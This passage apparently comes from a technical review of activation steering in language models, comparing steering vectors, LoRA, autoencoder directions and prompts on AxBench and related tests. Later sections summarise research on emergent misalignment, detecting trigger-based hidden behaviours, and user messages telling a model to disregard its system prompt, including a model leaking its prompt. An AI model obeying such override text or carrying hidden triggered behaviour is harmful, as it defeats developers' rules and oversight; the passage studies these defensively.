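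The gap was smallest for traits such as writing in French or as a pirate, at 0.45 against 0.20. For transformations, such as returning the last word of the input, it was 0.87 against 0.10. A difference in means can capture a style that appears in every sentence, but it seems to miss whatever makes the model carry out a procedure. On the AxBench concepts in Gemma-2-2B, the shift adapter scored 0.87 and the difference in means 0.21.

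The shift adapter has a separate trained vector, with its own strength, at every layer. This could explain part of its lead but not all of it, because at a single layer of Gemma-2-9B the RePS vector scored 0.892 and the difference in means scored 0.322.

Yang and colleagues repeated their tests with 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144. On the 9B model, the RePS vector gained 0.583 and A-PSR 0.914, compared with 0.209 for the difference in means and only 0.095 for LoRA. Extraction might be expected to do best with so few examples, because an average of a few activations is already a fair estimate, but two of the three trained methods beat it. LoRA's drop may be due more to the settings than to the method, since the same number of passes through fewer examples means fewer updates.

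### The case for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder provides thousands of directions without anyone having to choose the concepts beforehand. Its low score in AxBench could be because the labels misdescribe what the directions represent, or because the directions respond to a concept in text without making the model write about it.

Wu, Arora and colleagues partly tested the first explanation. They used their training examples, rather than the published labels, to find the direction that best detected each concept. Steering with these directions did not improve the average score, which was 0.157, compared with 0.165 for the labelled directions. So a direction that detects a concept well can still be poor at producing it.

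Arad, Mueller and Belinkov responded in 2025 that autoencoders steer well if one selects the right directions. They proposed an output score, which estimates how strongly a direction affects what the model writes, rather than which inputs activate the direction.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, combined this score with better labels. The labels were tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their own questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They measured how well each direction's activity on a post predicted each tag, dropped rare tags and directions with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. To steer Gemma-2-9B, they fixed the chosen direction's activity at a high value on every token.

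With directions from several of the forums, the steering score came close to AxBench's LoRA score of about 0.6. One hundred random directions with their original labels scored about as badly as in AxBench, so the improvement came from the choice of directions and labels. Removing the output score did little harm, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the cleaner labels and the search for directions that match them.

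Prompting improved too, because "baseball" is easier to act on than most AxBench labels. Prompting stayed ahead overall, but the gap between the two nearly closed on the concept score alone. The autoencoder directions brought in the right topic but damaged the rest of the answer more, and Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe this kind of steering as controlled damage.

These results show that autoencoder directions can steer a model, but they do not overturn AxBench's ranking, because the two tests measure different things. AxBench starts from a concept and tests interventions for it. Jørgensen and Hansen started from about 131,000 directions and kept the concepts that some direction matched well, so their method does not help a developer whose concept is not among them. They also compared their scores with LoRA's old score on the old labels. A LoRA trained on "baseball" would probably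 improve too, as prompting did. RePS vectors now score much higher than LoRA's 0.6 on this model.

### Flaws in the benchmark

AxBench takes its concepts from autoencoder labels, and Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that these labels lean towards single words and miss more abstract ideas. One label is "numbers and their related formatting in data representation", and Jin and colleagues show how different methods express it when answering a question about caring for a wooden table. The prompted model compared good care to a number's precise digits and got a concept score of 0. FLAS numbered the steps, gave intervals in months and humidity in per cent, and got a concept score of 2. The label is so vague that the ranking depends on how the judge interprets it.

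The judge does not check facts either. When asked why stars are hard to see in cities, the FLAS model wrote that 181,000 artificial lights illuminate the night sky and attributed the claim to a US government agency. This answer scored 1.2, while the prompted model's sensible explanation of light pollution scored 0 because it contained no numbers. The benchmark can therefore reward a model for making up figures when the concept requires numbers.

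To check the judge, Wu, Arora and colleagues had five people rate 30 steered answers each. The judge's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.58, and the human raters' ratings correlated with each other at 0.57. The judge is therefore about as reliable as one more person, which is adequate for averages over thousands of answers. But averaging does not remove a consistent bias, such as the apparent preference for longer answers that Wu, Yu and colleagues noticed. Jørgensen and Hansen also found several answers that plainly covered the labelled topic but got a concept score of 0.

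Another flaw is that the original training answers with and without the concept respond to different instructions. For a text concept, the answers with the concept all respond to general text instructions, while the answers without it respond to a mix of 70% text, 15% code and 15% mathematics instructions. A difference in means for gambling therefore also contains some of the difference between prose and code. The paired answers used for RePS avoid this.

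The mismatch does not seem to be the main reason extracted vectors score so low. Yang and colleagues also used matched pairs, and their difference in means scored 0.219 and 0.346 at layer 20 of the two models, compared with 0.178 and 0.322 in AxBench. The two protocols differ in other ways, but if the mismatch were a serious problem, using matched pairs should have raised the scores more.

AxBench limits each answer to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which is too short to show whether a concept persists through a long answer or whether the text gradually becomes incoherent. The limit also penalises a prompted model that answers the question first and brings up roulette afterwards.

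Later papers changed the answer length, the judge, the concepts or the way of choosing the strength, and usually several of these at once. Limits on answer length range from 64 to 768 tokens. Training can also differ between papers that use the same name for a method. The score of the steering vector trained with language modelling rose from 0.024 to 0.788 on Gemma-2-9B after Wu, Yu and colleagues changed its training. The method gained only 0.057 in tests by Yang and colleagues, who trained it for just three passes and included the plain answers as well. A new method that beats "the steering vector" may therefore have beaten only a badly trained one. Differences between methods are trustworthy when one team has run both with equal care, and much less so when a table mixes scores from several papers.

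### Running costs

A steering prompt slows a model only slightly more than a steering vector does. The prompt adds text that the model must process with every request, while the vector adds a few thousand numbers to each token's activation, which takes almost no time.

Jin and colleagues print steering prompts of about 60 to 100 words, or very roughly 100 tokens. A model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so Gemma-2-2B does about 0.5 trillion operations to process 100 tokens and 2.6 trillion to write a 500-token answer. The prompt therefore adds 20% to the computation. It adds far less than 20% to the waiting time, because the hardware processes all the prompt tokens at once. Jin and colleagues measured 35 milliseconds for the 2B model to read an entire prompt and 34 milliseconds to write a single token.

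A server can also process the steering prompt once, store the result and reuse it for every request with the same concept. Each new token still has to attend to 100 more earlier tokens, which adds about 0.4% to its operations. The stored result contains about 5.3 million numbers, compared with 2,304 for a steering vector. This difference in size matters for a service that keeps thousands of concepts ready, but it matters little for one that uses a few.

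Training also takes computation. Jin and colleagues cite a figure of 666 trillion operations to train ReFT-r1 on one concept, enough to process the steering prompt from scratch about 1,300 times. If the server stores the prompt, the vector saves so little computation per request that the savings match the training computation only after about 60,000 answers of 500 tokens.

Methods that generate interventions from a description take longer to run than a plain vector. On the 2B model, a 128-token answer takes about 4.4 seconds without steering, 4.6 with HyperSteer and 6.7 with FLAS, which runs its network three times for every new token. Jin and colleagues expect better code to cut FLAS's extra time per token from 52% to 25–30%, but it would still be slower than a prompt.

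They also point out that AxBench's prompting uses extra computation that is easy to overlook, since another model has to write each steering prompt. But this takes only one short request per concept, and a larger model can do nearly as well without it. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, a fixed sentence telling Gemma-2-9B to include the concept gained 0.985, compared with 1.028 for a specially written prompt. Saving computation is therefore a weak reason to train a vector. Better reasons are that its strength can be adjusted and that it makes it harder for users to talk the model out of its instructions.

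## What the trained directions show about the model

When a steering vector makes a model write about gambling, the vector is sufficient to produce the concept. A high steering score does not show that the model relies on the same direction when it writes about gambling without steering, or that the direction represents gambling rather than something related, such as risk or money. Each of those claims needs separate evidence.

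### Detecting a concept and producing it

If a model used the same direction to recognize gambling in a text and to write about it, a vector that worked well for one should also work well for the other. AxBench tests both. For detection, Wu, Arora and colleagues take the dot product of the vector with each token's activation and combine the results into one score per text. The detection score introduced earlier, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), is based on pairing each text that contains the concept with each text that doesn't. It is the share of these pairs in which the text with the concept scores higher. If three gambling texts score 9, 7 and 4, and two other texts score 5 and 1, the gambling text scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

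The table gives averages over the two layers of each Gemma-2 model.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder direction that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, without activations | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Steering vector, language modelling | 0.912 | 0.026 |
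| Autoencoder direction with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The top three methods are statistically tied at detection, but their steering scores differ more than fivefold. Choosing autoencoder directions by how well they detect the concept raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

A probe's direction can detect a concept perfectly and still be the wrong direction for steering. Suppose the first number of an activation is the amount of gambling in the text plus its formality, and the second number is the formality alone. A probe can isolate gambling by subtracting the second number from the first, which gives the direction (1, −1). But adding (1, −1) to the activation also lowers the second number, which makes the text less formal. The direction that adds only gambling is (1, 0). A real activation mixes many more quantities, and much of a probe's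 direction may serve only to subtract the ones unrelated to the concept.

In this example, the difference in means would be (1, 0) if both sets of texts were equally formal on average. In AxBench, the difference in means steers better than the probe but still far worse than ReFT-r1, so the corrections cannot be the whole explanation. Another possible reason is that activations recorded from gambling texts largely reflect words already in the text, while steering has to change the words that come next.

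The detection scores, even an AUROC of 0.94, are also weak evidence about how the model represents a concept. A classifier that only counts words reaches 0.914 without seeing any activations, because texts that a language model writes to include a concept tend to contain telltale words.

A trained direction can also steer well but detect its concept poorly. The shift adapter of Gröger and colleagues steered almost as well as LoRA on the 500 AxBench concepts, but it beat chance at detection on only 374 of them. Raising its learning rate tenfold increased the steering score from 0.851 to 0.867 and lowered the detection AUROC from 0.607 to 0.571.

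Similarly, RePS vectors steer better than vectors trained with language modelling, but Wu, Yu and colleagues found that they detect concepts less well, even though the two vectors for a concept have a high cosine. With a cosine of 0.9, for example, the RePS vector still has a component perpendicular to the language-modelling vector that is 0.44 times its length. If an activation measures 5 along the language-modelling vector and 20 along that perpendicular direction, the language-modelling vector gives a reading of 5 and the RePS vector gives 0.9 × 5 + 0.44 × 20 = 13.3. If the 20 varies between texts for reasons unrelated to the concept, that variation can obscure the contribution of the 5 to the RePS reading.

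Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that training with language modelling gives better directions for the meanings of individual words. This fits the success of word counts on AxBench's detection test, which suits vectors that respond to single words.

ReFT-r1 shows that one direction can work fairly well for both detecting a concept and making the model express it. But its training objective requires a single direction to do both, so its success does not mean that the model itself uses one direction for both.

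### Reading a vector through the vocabulary

The logit lens, introduced in 2020 by the blogger nostalgebraist, is a quick way to check what a vector might mean. The vocabulary matrix normally turns the final activation into token scores (logits). The logit lens applies it to an activation from an earlier layer or to a steering vector. The highest-scoring tokens are those the vector would promote if no later layers changed its effect.

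Wu, Arora and colleagues applied this method to vectors that no one had trained directly. They first trained ReFT-r1 on about 16,000 concepts, then fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B to predict a concept's vector from its description. One test description covered business and financial terms "as well as formatting and coding indicators". The ten highest-scoring tokens for the predicted vector included "investment", "asset", "portfolio" and "market", but none for formatting or coding. The programming term "setVerticalGroup" was among the ten lowest, so the vector seems to match only the business and financial part of its description.

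Another description was the Chinese title of the *Tao Te Ching*. The highest-scoring tokens for its vector were all forms of "ethical", "moral" and "ethics". The first two characters of the title form the modern Chinese word for morality, so the network probably processed the title literally. A developer who relied on the description would have wrongly expected the vector to represent the Taoist book.

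Predicted vectors were nearly as good as trained ones at detection but worse at steering. At layer 20 of the 9B model, predicted vectors had an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.966 for trained ones, and a steering score of 0.466, compared with 0.630. Ranking texts evidently requires a less exact direction than controlling what the model writes.

The logit lens leaves out the layers after the edit, which can turn one vector into different words in different contexts. It also shows only which tokens a vector promotes, so it is poorly suited to procedures such as returning the last word of the input, where the right token depends on the input. Wu, Yu and colleagues found similar logit-lens results for RePS and language-modelling vectors, so the logit lens does not explain why one steers better than the other.

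A vector with a single label can also have separate parts. Gröger and colleagues trained 24 shift adapters on different lookup tables with the same keys and averaged them. Adding this average made models invent a table entry in 98% of answers, as if they were doing a lookup with nothing to find. The researchers then kept the average fixed and trained a second set of vectors on the entries of a new table. The second set had no visible effect alone, but adding it together with the average made the models return the new table's entries. The vector for one table therefore combined a general instruction to look something up with the contents of that table.

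### How the vectors are arranged

The relations between vectors may be more informative than any single vector. Wu, Arora and colleagues found that related concepts were close together in a two-dimensional plot of the 16,000 ReFT-r1 vectors. One cluster was for error messages, exceptions and file-access warnings.

They also tested whether Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B arrange concepts in similar ways. They trained vectors for the same concepts in both models and fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) from one set to the other. They applied the map to 500 concepts left out of the fitting. Vectors carried over from the 2B model to the 9B model had an AUROC of 0.974, slightly above the 0.966 of vectors trained in the 9B model. The carried-over vectors had a steering score of 0.541, compared with 0.630 for those trained in the 9B model.

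This is good evidence that the two models organise concepts in similar ways. However, some of the similarity could come from the training texts, because gpt-4o-mini wrote the concept answers for both. The two models also belong to the same family.

Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters for the same 75 behaviours in a wider range of models, 14 in all. Within each model they measured the angle between every pair of behaviours, then checked whether the pairs ranked in the same order across models. The rank correlation between models from different families averaged 0.64 and tended to be higher for more capable models. However, similarity did not rise with capability when it was measured by comparing inner products instead of the order of the angles.

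### Many vectors for one behaviour

Training the same behaviour twice can produce very different vectors. Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters from different random seeds and found cosines between them ranging from 0.13 in Tulu-3-8B-SFT to 0.91 in Gemma-2-2B. The Tulu vectors were about 83 degrees apart, so they share only a little, but that is still more than two random vectors with thousands of dimensions would share, since their cosine would be even closer to zero.

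The researchers then tested five equally spaced points on the straight line between two such adapters. Even at the worst point, the model typically kept 99% of the gain in the behaviour. On the line from a trained adapter to a random direction of the same length, it typically lost all the gain.

The result also held when the two adapters were trained on answers from different sources. For French, German and Spanish, one adapter was trained on the model's own answers under a system prompt, and the other on answers translated by a separate system. In all 33 combinations of model and language, points on the line between the two adapters kept at least 86% of the gain.

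A simple linear model would explain this. Suppose an added vector has three numbers, and the later layers produce pirate speech in proportion to the sum of the first two. The vector (0, 0, 4) then has no effect. The vectors (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0) are just as long and perpendicular to each other, but both have a sum of 4, as does every point on the line between them, including the midpoint (2, 2, 0). Different training runs could therefore end at different vectors that all work.

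In this example, the later layers respond to a single direction, (1, 1, 0), but neither trained vector points along it. A concept can therefore have one direction in the model even if separate training runs produce vectors with a low cosine similarity. When the similarity is low, a single trained vector may be a poor estimate of that direction.

Averaging several vectors should give a better estimate, because the parts that differ between runs partly cancel. Gröger and colleagues trained three adapters per trait, each on a separate set of eight examples. A single adapter kept 47% of the gain from training on the full data, while the average of the three kept 59%. A single adapter shrunk to the same length as the average kept only 50%, so most of the improvement from averaging came from a better direction.

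The low cosines may be partly specific to shift adapters. These adapters have a vector at every layer, so a change at one layer can make up for a change at another. A vector at a single layer has less freedom to vary. The high cosines between RePS and language-modelling vectors, which act at one layer, fit this explanation. But Wu, Yu and colleagues used one random seed for all their experiments, so they did not test how much the vectors vary between seeds.

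### How far a vector can turn

Gröger and colleagues also rotated each trained adapter and changed its length to measure how much of its gain remained. Across nine behaviours and 18 models, the adapter kept at least 90% of its gain when rotated by up to 34 degrees, and half when rotated by up to 50 degrees. It also kept at least 90% when scaled to between 0.80 and 1.34 times its trained length.

The result depends on which direction the vector is rotated towards. The table gives the largest rotations that kept 90% and 50% of the gain. The nine behaviours are those used to test LoRA's shared component, with the transformations and maps grouped as rules.

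| Turned towards | Traits, 90% kept | Traits, 50% kept | Rules, 90% kept | Rules, 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random direction | 31° | 44° | 43° | 58° |
| A mixture of other traits' vectors | 24° | 39° | not tested | not tested |
| Another behaviour's vector | 13° | 26° | 22° | 36° |

Rotating a trait vector towards a random direction reduces its effect about as much as shortening it. A 44-degree rotation leaves 72% of the vector's length along the original direction and halves the gain, as does shrinking the vector to 70% of its length without rotating it. The rotation also adds a random component almost as large as the part that remains, but this seems to have little effect on later layers.

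Rotating the vector toward another behaviour's vector has a much stronger effect. A 13-degree rotation keeps 97% of the original component, so the added component must cause most of the lost gain, even though it is only 22% of the vector's length. Later layers respond strongly to some directions and barely to others, and the directions that training finds for other behaviours are among those with a strong response.

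A tolerance of 34 degrees still excludes almost all directions, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every random direction is close to 90 degrees from a given vector.

The size of the region also depends on how much training the model itself has had. Gröger and colleagues trained three adapters for each of ten behaviours in OLMo-2-7B, then tested a grid of points on the plane through each set of three. The share of points with at least half the peak effect was 0.13 after 449 billion tokens of pretraining, 0.40 in the finished base model and 0.78 after supervised fine-tuning on instructions, and it barely changed in later training stages. Instruction tuning may therefore be a large part of why a behaviour is easy to steer in a chat model.

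### Whether the model normally uses the direction

Examples in a prompt can also make a model adopt a behaviour. Gröger and colleagues measured the average change that such examples cause inside the model. At the matrices where LoRA acts, this change was nearly perpendicular to LoRA's shared component, but the effects of the examples and of LoRA on the activations became more similar in later layers. So training does not necessarily find the direction that the model uses when examples in a prompt produce the same behaviour.

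Steered activations also lie unusually far from unsteered ones. Gröger and colleagues measured the distance from each steered activation to its eight nearest neighbours among activations from unsteered prompts. They divided this by the typical distance between unsteered activations and their own nearest neighbours, so a value of 1 is typical of unsteered activations. The table gives averages for the four traits. An adherence of 0 is the unsteered model's level.

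| Length relative to the trained vector | Relative distance | Adherence to the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1.79 | 0.14 |

At half the vector's trained length, activations stay within their usual range and the vector has little effect. It works best at a length that moves them outside that range, and fails when it moves them further. This suggests that effective steering requires leaving the region of ordinary activations, at least to some extent. It is more direct evidence about the activation manifold than the curves that Xu, Wu and colleagues fitted to output probabilities.

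The steered activations are far from those the comparison prompts produce, but this does not prove that the steered state is unnatural. None of the comparison prompts asked for a pirate or a grumpy critic, and a prompt that did might also produce activations far from the rest. A better test would compare steered activations with those from prompts that request the trait.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

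Removing a direction is a stronger test of whether a model uses it than adding one. If the model depends on the direction, its behaviour should change when the direction is gone. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) ran this test on models fine-tuned on a single narrow subject.

They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences across samples at each of the first five token positions. This is a difference in means between two models on the same text, rather than between two kinds of text in one model.

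They interpreted the difference vector with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeating tokens, then records which token the model predicts. They also steered the fine-tuned model with the vector to exaggerate whatever the model had learned.

Patchscope and steering often made the subject of the fine-tuning obvious. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Patchscope's ten most likely tokens for it included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering turned a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist into one about "cozy cat coffee".

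The study covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, an agent based on GPT-5 that saw these readings was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

When Minder and colleagues removed the difference, the fine-tuned models got worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. The models therefore used this direction, though its effect was partly harmful. The researchers suspect a form of overfitting in which the model learns to shift towards one subject everywhere because every training example shares it. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, but sometimes the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

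This may also help explain why constant vectors can replace so much of a LoRA. An adapter trained only on answers about gambling never has to learn when to leave gambling out, so a constant vector is enough. Training on a mixture of gambling and ordinary answers might produce a LoRA whose effect depends more on its input.

### Emergent misalignment and personas

Six of the 33 models show emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad advice in one area makes a model behave badly in others too. If one direction caused this broader change, studying it could show how a model develops a general character trait from narrow training.

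*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three such models, fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports. The models answered 168 prompts outside those areas eight times each, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers, respectively, were misaligned. Fine-tuning also made the misaligned answer more probable relative to the aligned one in at least 49 of 50 answer pairs for every model, and in nine of ten further pairs.

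The medical model wrote all the answers in these pairs, so the other two models had moved towards its kind of misalignment. Their similar behaviour makes a shared mechanism plausible but does not establish one, since very different vectors can have the same effect.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, the readings by Minder and colleagues mostly reflect the subject of the training data. Patchscope produced words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered the model with its activation difference, a request for a clean joke led to advice to "triple the risk". It would be easy to mislabel that difference as a misalignment direction, because the model is misaligned and its activations have shifted that way. To isolate the general trait, one would have to separate what the financial model shares with the medical and sports models from what is specific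 to finance.

Character traits are one candidate for the shared part. Minder and colleagues cite two 2025 papers on this idea. Chen and colleagues studied how to control character traits during fine-tuning with persona vectors, which are directions for those traits. Wang and colleagues showed that features representing personas can control emergent misalignment. Such control shows that changing the persona is enough to change the behaviour, but not that every misaligned model relies on the same persona.

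If an extracted vector fails to produce a persona, that is weak evidence that the model has no direction for it. Gröger and colleagues compared extracted vectors with trained ones. For a pirate and a grumpy critic, even the best extracted vectors scored slightly below the unsteered model, at −0.05 and −0.06, while trained shift adapters scored 0.29 and 0.19. Extraction came close to training on only one of the four traits, bullet points.

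Other methods look for the effects of fine-tuning without starting from a particular direction. *Diff Mining* compares the token scores of the fine-tuned and original models, and finds tokens that reveal the fine-tuning even on text unrelated to it. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) aim to describe the weight changes themselves in ordinary language.

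A constant trace may not reveal a behaviour that appears only after a specific trigger, because the model can act normally on other prompts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) addresses this case by fine-tuning a harmless model to match the suspect model's activations. If the two models' activations still differ unusually strongly on a prompt, that prompt is probably related to the trigger.

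## Suppressing a concept

A developer may want a model to avoid a subject even when users bring it up. For example, a homework helper for children should not write about gambling. A vector trained to make the model write about gambling can also suppress the subject. The developer can either subtract the vector from the activations or remove the activations' component along its direction.

### Subtracting the vector or removing the projection

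Subtracting the trained vector *w* is ordinary steering with a negative factor. A factor of −2 turns every activation *h* into *h* − 2*w*, whatever *h* contains.

Removal takes away only what is there:

*h* − ReLU(*h*·*w*)*w*/‖*w*‖².

The number *h*·*w*/‖*w*‖² is the activation's projection onto *w*, expressed as a multiple of *w*. Because of the ReLU, the formula changes only activations with a positive projection. Wu, Yu and colleagues adapted the formula from a 2003 paper by Dominic Widdows on negation in document search.

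Suppose again that the second of three numbers measures gambling, and let *w* = (0, 2, 0), so that ‖*w*‖² = 4.

| Original activation | *h*·*w* | Steering factor of −2 | Positive projection removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5, 1) | 10 | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |
| (2, 1, 1) | 2 | (2, −3, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |
| (−1, −3, 1) | −6 | (−1, −7, 1) | (−1, −3, 1) |

Subtraction lowers the gambling value by 4 in every row, which is too little in the first row and more than necessary in the second. Removal sets both values to zero and does not change the third activation, because its projection is already negative.

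Subtracting too much can bring in unrelated words. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, for a model they built around labelled concept directions. Each direction raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others, so subtracting it raises the scores it used to lower. For example, subtracting a concept for academic and commercial publishing raised the scores of tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Their remedy also uses ReLU, but applies it to the token scores, so that it lowers only the scores of tokens that the concept promotes.

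A different weakness of removal is that *w* has to match the direction the model uses. Suppose later layers measure gambling as the sum of the second and third numbers, and an activation is (2, 5, 5). Removing its projection onto *w* gives (2, 0, 5), which only halves that sum. Subtracting 5*w* gives (2, −5, 5), which brings the sum to zero. Unlike removal, subtraction has a strength that a developer can keep raising until the output changes.

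*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats adding and removing a direction as complementary tests of whether the direction controls a behaviour. Wu, Yu and colleagues removed directions only during RePS training. They tested suppression with negative steering factors, so the scores below do not measure how well removal works.

They also report suppression scores only for steering vectors, not for LoRA or LoReFT at rank 4. LoReFT may be awkward to reverse. With a factor of −1, the new value along each of its directions is twice the old value minus the target. If the target for gambling is 3, a value of 0 falls to −3, but a value of 5 rises to 7. RePS samples negative factors when it trains LoReFT, so training might find targets that avoid such increases.

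### When users ask for the concept

For the basic test, Wu, Yu and colleagues had a language model rewrite everyday requests so that each one also asked for the concept. They compared steering vectors with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's message. The system prompt, written by gpt-4o-mini, told the model to avoid the concept.

The suppression score is the steering score with the concept rating reversed, so that a rating of *c* counts as 2 − *c*. A fluent, relevant answer without any gambling scores 2, one with a slight mention scores 1.5, and one full of gambling scores 0.

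| Model and layer of the vector | System prompt | Language-modelling vector | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 1.397 | 1.211 | 1.205 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 1.396 | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.447 | 1.154 | 1.100 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.431 | 0.862 | 0.834 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.297 | 0.912 | 1.035 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.258 | 0.940 | 1.031 |

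The system prompt scores highest in every row, as prompting mostly does when the goal is to express a concept. Late layers are again a poor choice, since moving the RePS vector to the later layer lowers its score by about 0.27 on both Gemma-2 models.

The language-modelling vectors suppress concepts surprisingly well, given that their training never included negative factors. They score slightly higher than RePS on Gemma-2 and about 0.1 lower on Gemma-3. A vector trained only to add a concept can evidently also suppress it, at least in part.

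The size of that part is unclear because the comparison has no score for a model without any defence. Such a model would earn points because it would sometimes leave the concept out or mention it only briefly.

### When users tell the model to ignore its instructions

The ranking changed when the users' messages also told the model to disregard its system prompt. For this test, Wu, Yu and colleagues used 20 rules like those developers put in system prompts, such as answering only in Spanish or including at least four hashtags. They trained a vector to make the model follow each rule, then subtracted it to stop the model from following that rule. Short programs checked whether the answers followed the rule, and a language model judged their relevance and fluency.

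They first ran the 20 rules without the override and used those results to choose each vector's factor. They also tried placing the forbidding prompt after the user's message instead of before it.

| Defence | 12B, no override | 12B, override | 27B, no override | 27B, override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt placed first | 0.769 | 0.427 | 0.774 | 0.275 |
| Prompt placed last | 0.815 | 0.171 | 0.815 | 0.135 |
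| Language-modelling vector | 1.041 | 0.728 | 0.969 | 0.700 |
| RePS vector | 1.104 | 0.870 | 0.960 | 0.734 |

On the 27B model, the RePS vector scores 0.734 under the override, and the prompt placed first scores 0.275. The vector already scored higher on these rules without the override, which explains part of the gap, so the relative drop is a fairer measure of robustness. The override lowered the score of the prompt placed first by 64% and that of the RePS vector by 24%.

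The prompt is vulnerable because the developer's rule and the user's override are both text in the same context. The model has to favour one of them, and the same ability makes it obey either, so improving that ability can help the attacker. Results from the two Gemma-3 models fit this explanation. Without the override, the prompt placed first worked equally well on both, but with the override, the larger model scored much lower. This is only two models, but Wu, Yu and colleagues describe the same trend across all four they tested.

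A vector is not part of the text, and the software subtracts it at every token whatever the user writes. But the user's words change the activations it is subtracted from. For example, if subtraction lowers the gambling value by 4, and a more insistent request raises the value before subtraction from 5 to 9, the result is 5 instead of 1. This may be why the vectors also became less effective under the override. Removing the projection would bring either value to zero, so it might work better here if the direction is right.

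The override also targeted prompts. The test did not include users who knew the defence was a vector and might look for wording that gets round it.

In another test, the context contained up to 200 example exchanges that broke the rule. As the number of examples grew, the RePS vector on Gemma-3-12B did much better than the prompt placed first, but only about as well as the prompt placed last. With the prompt placed last, however, the model tended to reveal the prompt's contents in its answer.

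Zhengxuan Wu, first author of the RePS paper, argues in the blog post *On representation steering* (2025) that vectors are the safer choice "when dependable suppression is needed". The scores support "safer" more than "dependable", since with an average of 0.734 out of 2, many answers could still have followed the rule or been poorly written.

### Rules that were hard to suppress

On Gemma-3-12B, results varied widely between rules. The vectors were effective at suppressing emojis, exclamation marks and answers in a given language, but did poorly on the passive voice, the past tense and double line breaks between paragraphs.

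Wu, Yu and colleagues attribute this to how much each rule departs from the model's usual writing. The model rarely answers an English question in Chinese, so a Chinese example differs sharply from the plain answer and provides a clear training signal. Plain answers already contain past tense and line breaks, so the two answers in a training pair differ much less.

Some rules may also be harder to avoid than others. The model can suppress Chinese just by writing as it normally would, but suppressing the past tense means giving up something ordinary English needs. It is hard to answer a question about the fall of Rome without the past tense, and a better training signal would not change that.

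### Does suppression remove the concept?

A model that never mentions gambling may still represent it internally. Subtraction removes no information at the layer where it acts. It shifts every activation by the same amount, so a linear probe with a new threshold can detect gambling as accurately as before. In the table of activations above, subtraction turns gambling values of 5, 1 and −3 into 1, −3 and −7, preserving their order. Removal turns them into 0, 0 and −3. This erases the difference between the first two along *w*, but those activations may still differ along other directions. Neither method changes the weights or the earlier layers' activations for a given text.

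Suppressing a concept by prompt also leaves it in the model's activations. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B to describe a scene without mentioning something, such as an arctic landscape without a white bear. They trained probes to detect 17 such concepts from activations averaged over all tokens. At the layer with the largest effect, the probes gave the concept an average probability of 0.79 when the prompt forbade it, 0.76 when the prompt asked for it, and 0.16 when the prompt did neither.

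Much of this is unsurprising, because a prompt that forbids white bears contains the words "white bear". But the probes still gave 0.66 when the prompt described the forbidden thing without naming it. The answers were also slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers to neutral prompts. For example, a model told not to mention self-harm often discussed crisis management and safety planning.

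Steering can also change what a model does without changing what it represents. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, models have one direction for refusing a request and another for judging it harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tends to make the model refuse without changing whether it judges the request harmful.

More direct evidence comes from unlearning, which tries to make a model lose particular knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) does this with extracted vectors. When a question resembles the material to be forgotten, the method subtracts a vector for that material from the activation, then restores the activation's original norm. It leaves activations for other questions unchanged. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, accuracy fell from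 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on general questions fell by less than one percentage point.

Turani and colleagues also tried replacing steering with an instruction to refuse. On a forgetting score from 0 to 1, based on the probability the model assigns to the true answers, the instruction reached 0.13 and steering reached 0.68. The instruction stopped the model from giving the answers but left their probability mostly intact, while steering lowered it.

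The knowledge remains in the weights, however, and switching the vectors off brings it back. Turani and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for services that keep their weights private. Suppression can also be detectable. The steered model predicted the forgotten material worse than material it had never seen, so an observer who knew about the defence could tell the two apart with an AUROC of about 0.75.

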